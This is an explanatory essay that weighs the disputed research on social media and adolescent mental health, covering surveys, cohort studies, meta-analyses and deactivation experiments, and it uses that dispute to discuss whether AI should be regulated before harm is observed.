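# Disputed evidence on social media harms and the case for regulating AI before harm is observed

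## The dispute over social media and the question it raises for AI

Social media are online services, such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, where people post material and see what others have posted, usually in an order that an algorithm chooses. For more than fifteen years researchers have disagreed about whether these services harm the people and societies that use them. The disagreement has become a precedent in the debate over how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Some people think it shows that governments waited too long to act, while others think it shows that people became more afraid than the facts justified.

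Facebook opened to US college students in 2004, reached one million users that year and had 1.94 billion monthly users by early 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *Facebook is about to hit 2 billion users* (2017). Twitter followed in 2006 and Instagram in 2010. Surveys by the Pew Research Center (2015) found that 7% of American adults used at least one social network in 2005, 50% in 2011 and 65% in 2015. Later services spread faster, with TikTok taking two years to pass 15 million users in the UK.

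Most of the dispute concerns three alleged harms. Many parents and clinicians, and some psychologists, blame social media for worsening mental health among teenagers. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 44% of US parents named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. Other critics say the platforms increase political polarization, especially affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. The third alleged harm is the spread of misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims that reach large audiences because users share them and algorithms promote them.

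All three disputes are about cause. Graphs of teenagers' symptoms rising through the 2010s, as smartphones spread, did much to start the alarm. The psychologist Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, objects that such graphs often cover a conveniently short period, and that trends like these rise and fall without anyone knowing why. Calling social media a cause means claiming that the teenagers would have fared better without it, but nobody can observe the same teenager, or the same country, both with and without Instagram. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, judge that research on the causal effects is still inconclusive. They add that a government that misunderstands the cause may pass a rule that changes nothing.

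### How researchers look for a cause

Since direct observation is impossible, researchers compare people who differ in their exposure to social media. The methods vary in where that difference comes from.

In an observational study, researchers record what people do and how they fare, without intervening. They might ask a thousand teenagers how many hours they spend on Instagram and how often they feel hopeless. The *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), conducted by British academics for the UK government, examined earlier reviews of such work and found a small but consistent correlation between more time on social media and poorer self-reported mental health among adolescents. The platforms could be making teenagers unhappy, or unhappy teenagers could be turning to their phones, which researchers call reverse causation. Something else, such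 as poverty or trouble at home, could also be causing both. A cohort study, which measures the same people repeatedly, helps show which came first. If heavy use in one year precedes low mood in the next, reverse causation becomes less likely, but a divorce in the family could still have caused both.

A randomized experiment addresses this problem by assigning the treatment by chance. With enough participants, the two groups will resemble each other on average, even in traits nobody measured. In one such experiment on Facebook during a US election, some users saw a message that let them announce they had voted and showed them how many others had done so, while a comparison group saw no such social information. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and about 280,000 more among their friends. When one person's treatment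 changes other people's behaviour, the effect is called spillover. An analysis of only the treated users would have missed most of the extra votes.

In a natural experiment, an outside event divides people into groups roughly as a coin toss would. Facebook reached American colleges at different dates, so economists could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that didn't yet. The comparison is valid only if the order of arrival had nothing to do with students' mental health. If Facebook had gone first to colleges where stress was already rising for other reasons, economists would wrongly attribute that rise to Facebook.

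### Effect sizes, standards of proof and two kinds of error

An effect size expresses how large a difference is, in units that can be compared between studies. One common unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose teenagers average 50 points on a wellbeing questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 10, and heavy users of social media average 48. The heavy users' average is 0.2 standard deviations lower, which researchers write as d = 0.2 (or g, a version corrected for small samples). The other common unit is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two measures have no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, so r = 0.1 corresponds to 1%.

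It is hard to judge whether such a number is small. If doctors diagnosed depression in everyone whose symptom score was at least two standard deviations above the average, and scores followed a bell curve, about 23,000 people in every million would qualify. If everyone's score then rose by 0.1 standard deviations, about 29,000 would qualify with the same cutoff, a quarter more. The same average of 0.1 could also arise if a tenth of teenagers got worse by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that researchers have reported both "large" and "small" effects from a single dataset, the American school survey Monitoring the Future.

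A standard of proof is how strong evidence must be to justify a decision. A civil jury in California need only find a claim more likely true than not. In March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube, according to Politics and Rights Review's *Social Media Ban* (2026). Scientists usually want stronger evidence than a civil jury needs before they treat an effect as established.

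They are often also answering a different question. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old whose death by suicide in 2017 a London inquest attributed to depression and "the negative effects of online content". They note that scientists are still debating whether and how such technologies do harm. The inquest's finding and the scientific debate need not conflict, because the inquest concerned one girl and the material she had seen, whereas much of the research concerns the average effect on millions of people, most of whom saw something else.

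Any standard can lead to false alarms, where a regulator acts against something safe, and missed harms, where it fails to act against something harmful. Suppose a regulator faces ten products, each with a 30% chance of being harmful. If it acts only when harm is more likely than not, all ten stay on the market, and on average three of them are harmful. If it acts when the chance of harm is at least 25%, it removes all ten, and on average seven of them are safe. Better evidence would reduce both errors, but changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

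With social media, either error would do harm. Among British 8- to 17-year-olds, 68% say it helps them feel closer to their friends all or most of the time, and a needless ban would take that away. The UK government study also warns that blaming online harms alone could distract from other causes of poor mental health. It reports the opposite concern too, that harm keeps accumulating while officials wait for better evidence. Australia barred under-16s from social media in December 2025 without waiting. CP24's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026) describes one of the first evaluations, which found that the ban had barely changed teenagers' scrolling habits. So a government can also act and still fail to reduce the supposed harm.

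### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Better evidence is slow to arrive because a study can take four years or more from the first funding application to publication, according to the UK government study. By then, the platform being studied may look quite different.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To control a technology, a society needs to know its harmful effects and have the power to change it. Collingridge argued that the knowledge and the power tend to come at different times. The Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, he argued, change has become expensive and slow.

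A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains why. Early on, a technology's design is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after large numbers of people have adopted it and rearranged their habits and institutions around it. By then, companies, workers and customers also have an interest in keeping it as it is.

Social media followed this course only in part. The platforms became hard to change, but most of the knowledge that Collingridge expected to come late has still not come. In 2019, fifteen years after Facebook's launch, the UK's Chief Medical Officers found too little evidence to tell whether screens and social media increased children's risk of harm. In 2024 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine still could not determine social media's overall effect on young people's wellbeing across the population.

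The dilemma does not always hold. Rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and later largely succeeded in cleaning them up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes such successes to scientists' existing understanding of how pollutants travel and what they do, even when the machines that emitted them were new. It adds that acting late works only if the damage does not become sudden or irreversible in the meantime. The harder cases include risks that depend on how people and societies respond to an invention, and risks from diffuse, ill-defined capabilities. Neither social media nor general-purpose AI looks like an easy case, because the effects of social media depend heavily on how people respond and general-purpose AI is an extremely diffuse capability.

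Collingridge also proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite the remedies less often than the dilemma. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, rather than depend on one, and to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can correct cheaply.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the same difficulty in AI the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, the second in a series that began after governments met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. According to the report, AI systems gain new capabilities quickly, while evidence about the risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do damage, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed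 to serious harm.

Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues worry that a bad rule might too. They trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding, since developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and to AI companies holding information about their products that outsiders lack. Competition makes the dilemma worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

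Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as robust for some AI risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For others, particularly those that future capabilities may bring, the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory, and there might be no record of some of these harms before they occur. Meanwhile, more people are using AI. The report by Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and in September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. The report does not recommend a particular policy.

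### Two opposite inferences

People who do recommend policies often cite the history of social media but draw opposite conclusions from it, even when they agree that the evidence of harm stayed inconclusive while the platforms grew.

One inference favours anticipatory regulation, meaning rules that governments adopt before anyone has observed the harm in question or established its cause. Orben and Matias, who want researchers to start testing remedies on less evidence than they now require, defend a relative of it. In its bare form it runs:

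1. Social media reached most of the population before researchers could tell whether it did harm.
2. While they were trying to find out, the platforms became hard to change, and any harm they did went on.
3. AI is spreading and changing faster than social media did, and research has not sped up to match.
4. Therefore governments should act earlier on AI, before the evidence of harm is conclusive.

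The opposite inference treats the missing proof as a warning about the alarm. Alajaji (2026), in *The Science is Not Settled*, written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues the social media half of it against bills in several US states. Extended to AI, it runs:

1. Politicians, parents and popular authors became convinced that social media was doing grave harm to whole populations.
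2. Many years of research have not clearly shown harm on that scale.
3. Restrictions that rest on such alarm have costs of their own, and they may not work.
4. For many of the feared harms from AI, the alarm has even less observation behind it.
5. Therefore governments should not restrict AI on the strength of alarm, and should wait for evidence of harm.

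## Surveys and cohort studies of teenagers' mental health

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, separate two questions that are often confused in arguments about teenagers and social media. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, wrote *The Anxious Generation*, a widely read book blaming social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health, and Zachary Rausch is his research partner. Their "product safety question" is whether ordinary use today puts teenagers at substantially higher risk of problems such as depression, or regularly exposes them to direct harms such as sexual extortion. Their "historical trends question" is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in teenage depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed in many Western countries.

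A product can be unsafe for many users without contributing much to a national trend. Haidt and Rausch believe social media is unsafe and contributed substantially to the trend. They acknowledge that the second claim is harder to support, because today's surveys and experiments can't show by themselves what changed more than a decade ago.

They also cite experiments and the companies' internal surveys, but the most common kind of study is a one-off survey of young people's hours on social media and their mood.

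### The dispute over pooled outcomes

Some of these surveys show large differences in depression between heavy and light users of social media. Researchers compared 10,904 children at age 14 from the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows people born in the UK around 2000. Those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys spent five or more hours. Among girls alone the ratio was 2.65, which Haidt and Rausch compared with the ratios for sleeping less than seven hours (2.45) and for poverty (1.22).

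Other researchers find almost no correlation between social media use and wellbeing. A 2022 meta-analysis by Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled the results of 226 studies and found a correlation of r = 0.01. The National Academies cited this result in their 2024 report, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, then cited that report to the US Senate in his company's defence.

Haidt and Rausch object that the wellbeing measure mixed very different things, combining anxiety and depression with happiness, a sense of purpose and the quality of social life. Hancock's team also reported the outcomes separately, with correlations of 0.18 for anxiety and 0.13 for depression. A combined score could hide these correlations. If heavier users feel somewhat more anxious but also somewhat closer to their friends, the two differences will largely cancel out in the average.

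Both sets of numbers can be correct. The blended score is more useful for judging whether heavier users are worse off overall, but a reader worried about depression needs the depression figure. Even the larger correlations are modest. When squared, they account for about 3% of the variation in anxiety and 2% in depression.

Researchers also disagree about a 2019 paper by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, British psychologists who have long doubted the more alarming claims. Across three large datasets, they found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing. Critics reanalysed the same datasets and found much larger associations when they looked at social media rather than all technology, depression and anxiety rather than general wellbeing, and girls rather than all teenagers.

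Analyzing outcomes, technologies and subgroups separately is risky, because a researcher who is free to choose among them can usually find a larger correlation somewhere. Haidt and Rausch fairly reply that they were concerned about depression and anxiety in girls from the start. But separating the outcomes only makes the correlation clearer and doesn't show what caused it.

### Reverse causation and confounding

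The correlation between social media use and distress could, for example, reflect reverse causation, in which distress leads teenagers to use social media more, or confounding, in which a third factor, such as a difficult home, raises both.

Researchers try to remove confounding by adjusting for background factors, which means comparing teenagers who are alike in those respects. *Navigating the adolescent digital playground* reports results with and without this adjustment, using data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which began with about 11,800 American children aged nine and ten. Among roughly 2,500 of them, each additional standard deviation of social media use was associated with 0.056 standard deviations more anxiety and depression. Adjustment reduced the figure to 0.029, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero, but it made almost no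 difference for problems such as aggression and rule-breaking (0.081 before and 0.083 after).

Twins allow a stricter comparison because they share a home, and identical twins also share nearly all their genes. Researchers at Karolinska Institutet compared Swedish twins within the same families. According to forskning.se's *Samband mellan skärmtid och psykisk ohälsa kan ha överskattats* (2026), upbringing and genes may account for a large part of the link between heavy screen time and poor mental health. The study included nearly 22,000 twins, according to Persson's *Skärmtidens risker kan ha överdrivits kraftigt* (2026), but it measured all screen time rather than social media use alone.

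Adjustment can also remove too much. Suppose social media keeps a girl awake at night, and lack of sleep then makes her depressed. A researcher who compares her only with girls who sleep equally badly will miss part of the harm social media did. Whether poor sleep is a confounder or a step between social media use and depression depends on whether the poor sleep or the social media use came first, and a single survey can't show that.

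### The UK government's review

Orben also led the UK government study, which is dated May 2025 but came out in January 2026. Przybylski was a co-author and Rausch was a peer reviewer, so people from both sides of the dispute were involved. Part of the study was an umbrella review, which is a review of earlier reviews.

Orben's team found seven reviews on time spent on social media and judged only one to be of high quality. Most of the studies in those reviews were also poor. One-off surveys showed a small, consistent correlation between heavier use and poorer mental health. There was some evidence from cohort studies that heavier use came before a decline in mental health, but the strength of the link varied and some studies found none. The team found no experiments that had reduced social media use among healthy adolescents. They concluded that researchers were still poorly equipped to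 determine a causal effect on the population.

The low quality of the studies doesn't favour either side of the dispute. Most rely on teenagers' own estimates of how many hours they spend on social media. If teenagers misremember at random, the errors will tend to hide a real association, but if unhappy teenagers are more likely to overestimate their use, the errors can create a false one.

The team also looked for reviews of how time spent with AI chat applications affects adolescents' mental health, and found none.

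### The large cohort studies of 2026

Two cohort studies that made the news in January 2026 together covered more than 125,000 young people. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) presented both as evidence that the "panic" over social media doesn't hold up, but only one of them gives that reading much support.

Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues followed 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester for *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other* (2025). The pupils were about twelve and a half at the start. Each autumn from 2021 to 2023 they reported their hours on social media and answered ten questions about worry and low mood. At the first survey, the correlation between hours on social media and these symptoms was 0.24 for girls and 0.10 for boys.

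The researchers then split every pupil's answers into a usual level and the ups and downs around it. This compares each pupil with themselves, which removes stable differences between pupils, such as family background. A year of heavier use than usual did not lead to worse symptoms than usual a year later. The standardized estimate for girls was −0.006, which is practically zero, and the estimates for boys were also indistinguishable from zero. Symptoms did not predict later use either, which counts against reverse causation over the same interval.

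This is good evidence against harm that builds up after an increase in use and is still there a year later. The method is much weaker for other kinds of harm. In the first two surveys, girls who were using social media more than usual also tended to feel worse than usual, which is the pattern we would see if the harm came and went within months. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a gap of twelve months could miss such harm. The method also excludes any harm that stays constant. A girl who spent five hours a day on social media and was miserable in all three years would add almost nothing to the estimate, because neither her use nor her mood changed. Across the whole sample, girls who usually used social media more did usually have more symptoms.

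In the other January study, Ben Singh of the University of South Australia and colleagues analysed 100,991 students in grades 4 to 12, surveyed between 2019 and 2022. They found a U-shaped pattern, with moderate users doing best. According to HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens*, the odds of low wellbeing in grades 7 to 9 were 3.13 times as high for the heaviest users as for moderate users among girls, and 2.25 times as high among boys. For girls, this means that if 10% of moderate users had low wellbeing, about 26% of the heaviest users would. In grades 10 to 12, students who didn't use social media also did worse than moderate users, with odds of low wellbeing 1.79 times as high for girls and 3.00 times as high for boys.

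The tripled odds among heavy users are hardly evidence that social media is harmless. However, the students answered fewer than two surveys each on average, so Singh's team was largely comparing different students, and confounding remains a serious possibility at both ends of the U. For example, lonely teenagers may have fewer reasons to open an account. The U shape still casts doubt on an extrapolation by Haidt and Rausch. They take an earlier estimate that each extra hour a day raises the odds of depression by 13%, and infer that average use in the US, about five hours, raises the risk by more than half compared with little or no use. That calculation assumes that the first hour does as much harm as each later hour.

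Cohort studies from Sweden and Melbourne then seemed to contradict each other. The Swedish researchers surveyed more than 5,500 pupils aged 15 and 16 in spring 2017 and reached just over 3,000 of them again five years later. Karolinska Institutet's *Social media use during adolescence not linked to later mental ill-health* (2026) reports a weak association between hours spent on social media at 15 and mental health symptoms in young adulthood, but the association disappeared after the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health and other background factors. The education blogger Pedro (2026) writes in *Does Time on Social Media Predict Later Mental Health?* that these factors included impulsiveness and parental support, and that the association was no stronger in girls.

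Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, used yearly surveys of 1,195 children in Melbourne. After adjusting for earlier symptoms, bullying, sleep and other factors, they estimated that using social media for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, led to 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 adolescents a year later (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9), a 29% relative increase in risk. The estimate was largest for girls aged 12 and 13, at 10.8 per 100, though the interval was wide (2.7 to 18.9). They found no clear overall effect on anxiety or self-harm.

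These results can be partly reconciled. The Swedish pupils were already past the age at which the Melbourne estimates were largest, and an effect could have faded over five years. The Swedish team also adjusted for the mental health problems that pupils already had at 15, so if social media had harmed some of them at 12 or 13, the adjustment would have removed that harm from the result. Vijayakumar and colleagues instead adjusted for symptoms from the year before, and left same-year symptoms out of their main analysis because social media might already have caused them. The Melbourne study's weakness is missing data, as four in five participants lacked at least one answer across eleven years of surveys and the researchers had to fill the gaps statistically.

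The Swedish study was published nine years after its first questionnaire. The researchers warn that social media use in 2017 may not resemble use today.

In December a team led by Jason Nagata, a pediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, published a study of 11,279 adolescents from the ABCD cohort in the journal *Pediatrics*. The team measured problematic use rather than hours. Each year for five years, adolescents with a social media account rated how often they failed to cut back, felt restless when they couldn't log on, or had similar experiences, and parents reported the adolescents' symptoms. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) reports that problematic use and depressive symptoms each predicted a later rise in the other during the middle teenage years, especially among girls. The team found no such cycle for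 anxiety.

Social media use and distress may each cause the other, so asking which came first is less useful than it looks. But measures of problematic use overlap with distress more than measures of hours do. One questionnaire item, for example, is about using social media to lift a bad mood, and depressed teenagers have more bad moods. *One social media habit linked to anxiety and depression in teens* (Laws, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of more than 4,000 adolescents that has the same problem. Comparing oneself with others online accounted for 20 to 26% of the variation in symptoms of depression and two anxiety disorders, far more than any study of hours has found. Researchers may have been measuring the wrong thing for years, but depressed teenagers may also compare themselves unfavourably with other people wherever they are.

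The choice of comparison can reverse a result. *Social media and young people's mental health* (Pedro, 2026) describes a study by Alva Tang and colleagues of 9,747 children from the ABCD cohort. When a child used social media more than usual, slightly weaker cognitive control (the ability to hold attention and resist impulses) followed two years later, and slightly more depressive symptoms followed that. Yet children who used social media more than other children had better cognitive control. The two findings are compatible, since heavy users may differ from their peers in many other ways, but a newspaper could report either one as the study's result.

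### The critics' case and the reply

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the review in *Nature* that journalists most often cite against Haidt. She argued that where studies find links over time, they suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently, not that social media makes them depressed. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cited do not support this, and that most of the recent high-quality cohort studies find that heavier use predicts later depression.

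The newer cohort studies fit neither position well. The Manchester researchers found that neither social media use nor mental health predicted the other, while Nagata's team found that each predicted the other. Haidt and Rausch describe the cohort evidence as "clear and consistent", but that is hard to defend given the results from Manchester and Sweden.

The best support for the view that social media harms teenagers comes from a meta-analysis by Samantha Teague and colleagues, who pooled 153 cohort studies covering about 360,000 participants. Dolan (2026) reports in *Massive analysis of longitudinal data links social media to poorer youth mental health* that heavier social media use was associated with later depression, anxiety, self-injurious thoughts and substance use. The team found no evidence that heavier users had better friendships. The associations with harm were small to moderate,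 comparable to those for a poor diet or too little exercise. Teague said that the studies cannot prove causation, partly because many did not adjust for how the children were doing at the start.

Ferguson objects instead to the size of the correlations. In large samples almost everything correlates weakly with almost everything else, so he and a co-author have proposed treating correlations below about 0.10 as probably meaningless. By that standard, the figures of 0.18 and 0.13 that Hancock's team reported count as real associations, but most estimates of change over time do not. In 2024 Ferguson and other colleagues published a meta-analysis whose title stated that there was no evidence of a correlation between time on social media and teenagers' mental health problems. Another team's meta-analysis that year linked heavier use to a range of such problems.

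Ferguson's 0.10 threshold is a useful warning against reading too much into tiny effects, but it is too strict for cohort studies. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey of psychological research in which the typical effect of one variable on a later measure of another was 0.07. The threshold would therefore exclude more than half of the effects psychologists find in such studies, whatever the subject. A weak average can also hide a strong effect on a minority, such as the girls of 12 and 13 in Melbourne.

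Not all researchers who find harm want bans. Mireille Toledano leads a cohort study of London schoolchildren that linked extended social media use to later depression and anxiety. In Imperial College London's *Children's extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety*, she said there was no evidence that a ban for under-16s would solve all the problems children face.

### From individual teenagers to the rise after 2012

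Even a reliable estimate of the harm to individuals would not settle what caused the historical trends. If the Melbourne estimate were entirely causal, and half of a country's teenagers went from less than an hour a day on social media to more than two, about three more teenagers in every 100 would have high depressive symptoms. A rise of that size would matter, but a much larger one would require other causes, or effects of social media that cohort studies miss.

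Haidt and Rausch argue that if a tenth of the roughly 39 million American adolescents on social media use it compulsively, that is almost four million people, and harm to millions is itself a change in the population. This inference is hasty because social media could harm four million teenagers and help as many others, and some of the four million might have developed a different compulsion without it. They also point out that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data. A decline that broad is difficult to blame on any one country's schools or economy, but other things besides social media also changed internationally in those years. Haidt and Rausch accept that their evidence makes the historical claim more plausible but does not prove it.

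Haidt and Rausch also argue that social media harms teenagers who don't use it. When most teenagers moved their social lives online, they spent less time together in person, and the few without accounts lost that company too. This could be why the older non-users in Singh's study did badly, although isolation that began before social media would produce the same figures. If Haidt and Rausch are right, social media has harmed both users and non-users in the same school, and researchers who compare the two groups will underestimate the harm.

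## Experiments in which people quit or cut back

Randomized experiments avoid the confounding that weakens surveys and cohort studies. In a typical trial, researchers recruit one or two hundred students and ask them about their mood. They tell a randomly chosen half to quit social media or stay under a daily limit, while the others carry on as usual. One to three weeks later, everyone answers the same questions again.

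Haidt and Rausch highlight a trial of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25. Those who cut their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks reported less depression and anxiety, and better sleep, than those who did not. Some other trials have found no effect, and in others people felt worse. Several teams have pooled these trials and reached conflicting conclusions.

### Why the pooled estimates disagree

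*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants. Restricting social media improved overall wellbeing by g = 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27). With problematic cases removed, the improvements were 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.22 for wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch rely heavily on these figures, but Burnell and colleagues called the evidence "only weak support" for restriction. With every trial included, the improvement in anxiety falls to 0.17 and the one in depression rises to 0.22.

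Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average improvement of d = 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that less time on social media would improve teenagers' mental health. That conclusion is too strong, because his interval includes not only zero but also the 0.17 that Burnell and colleagues found.

Ferguson's average also combines very different experiments. In some, participants looked at social media in a laboratory for half an hour or less, while in others they cut back for several weeks. He gave each study a single wellbeing score, whether the researchers had measured depression, loneliness or satisfaction with the day. The blogger David Stein left out the laboratory studies and sorted the rest by length and outcome in Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*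 (2024). Haidt and Rausch thank Stein for feedback on their own chapter. The table gives the averages of Ferguson's own effect sizes, where a positive number means cutting back helped.

| Length of the reduction | Trials that measured depression or anxiety | Trials that measured only other aspects of wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| One day | none | −0.18 (3 trials) |
| About one week | +0.25 (4 trials) | −0.21 (4 trials) |
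| Several weeks | +0.27 (7 trials) | +0.04 (3 trials) |

Haidt and Rausch put most weight on how long the experiments lasted. They argue that people who give up social media for a day or two go through something like withdrawal, and feel better only later. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues also reanalysed Ferguson's data, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. According to Haidt and Rausch, this reanalysis found that reductions of less than a week worsened mental health (d = −0.175) and longer ones improved it (d = 0.156).

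But in Stein's table, the results depend more on which outcome a trial measured than on how long it lasted. Trials that measured depression or anxiety found about the same benefit after one week as after several. Ferguson's single score per study could therefore hide a benefit, much as Hancock's blended score hid the correlations with anxiety and depression.

Each cell holds only a few trials, and Stein chose the categories after seeing the results. Elsewhere in the post, he sorts the same trials slightly differently and gets a smaller gap between the two kinds of outcome (+0.22 versus −0.03).

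Stein also alleges errors in Ferguson's data. Ferguson recorded a large harm from cutting back (d = −0.365) for one 2022 study. According to Stein, Andrew Lepp, one of the experimenters, agreed that the result pointed the other way. Stein reports that Ferguson replied that he was "comfortable with my interpretation of your data". Ferguson's interval only just includes zero, so correcting this one entry might be enough to move zero outside it.

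A third synthesis, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), covered 10 studies with 4,674 participants. Giving up social media had no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, and longer breaks did no better than shorter ones. Haidt and Rausch reply that most of these breaks lasted about a week or less, and that the review did not cover depression or anxiety.

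That reply explains only part of the conflict. Burnell and colleagues also found an improvement of 0.17 on positive measures of wellbeing. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a June 2026 meta-analysis of 35 studies and 7,160 people, reports a larger improvement in wellbeing (0.36) than in depression (0.22) or anxiety (0.19).

Trial size may matter as well. The studies in the abstinence review averaged about 470 participants, compared with about 170 in those that Burnell and colleagues pooled. Small trials produce more extreme results by chance, and if journals prefer striking results, the average of published trials will be too high. Trials that find harm can also go unpublished, as with one inside Meta that became public only through a lawsuit.

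The evidence on whether longer restrictions work better is mixed too. In the June 2026 meta-analysis, longer restrictions were associated with larger improvements in depression, but Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes two long trials that found no effect. Participants gave up social media for up to four weeks in one trial and limited their use to ten minutes a day for nine weeks in the other.

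On balance, the trials suggest that cutting back for a few weeks slightly reduces symptoms of depression and anxiety in young adults, but the effect on their general happiness is less certain. Average effects are also an incomplete summary, because for several outcomes in the June 2026 meta-analysis, more than three-quarters of the variation between trials reflected real differences rather than chance.

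### The Facebook and Instagram deactivation study

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment, which took place before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The team included Meta employees, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and text. The experiment's main purpose was to measure political effects, which the researchers reported separately.

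The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five additional weeks away. Since everyone had agreed to quit for at least a week, the two groups should have had more similar expectations than groups in the usual trial do. After the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

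Leaving Facebook improved a combined index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to slightly above the 52nd. The Instagram result is less certain. The researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and after they adjusted for the number of tests, the Instagram effect no longer met the threshold they had set in advance.

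Both effects are smaller than the average of 0.11 that Allcott and colleagues calculate for seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 on average.

Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger users.

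Phone-tracking data from about a quarter of the participants showed that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time in other apps, while people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it in other apps. So the Instagram experiment compared using Instagram with using TikTok, YouTube and everything else on the phone. It did not test what would happen if people gave up all social media, or spent the time with friends instead.

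Ferguson told Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that the study's questions "are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety" and that the weeks before an election reveal little about ordinary use. The first objection is fair, since three survey questions can't diagnose anyone. The second is weaker, because if election news were the problem, politically active people should have benefited more than others, and the difference was not significant. Ferguson's further claim that the study found no reliable evidence of an effect is defensible for Instagram but not for Facebook, where the result was still clearly significant after the correction for multiple tests.

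Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data without using the experiment. They compared heavier users with lighter ones, then followed the same people over time, much as cohort researchers do. Compared with the experimental results, these estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. This is a reason to distrust the cohort studies of teenagers, whichever side their results support.

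The experiment does not show what about Facebook makes people feel worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found that filtering toxic content raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, even though hostile posts are an obvious possible cause. They suggest that people felt lonelier or less morally superior to others. A regulator who ordered platforms to hide such posts could worsen users' mental health.

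### What a small average could mean for a population

Haidt and Rausch turn the trial results into an estimate for a whole population. They use the Warwick–Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale, on which national samples average about 51 points with a standard deviation of about 7. Some researchers treat a score below 41 as a sign of probable depression.

A score of 41 is (51 − 41) / 7 = 1.43 standard deviations below the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below it. If everyone cuts back and everyone's score rises by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a point and a half, the cutoff is then 1.65 standard deviations below the new average. The share of people below it drops by about a third, to 5.0%. Haidt and Rausch also run the calculation in reverse and infer that a return to normal use could raise the rate of depression by half.

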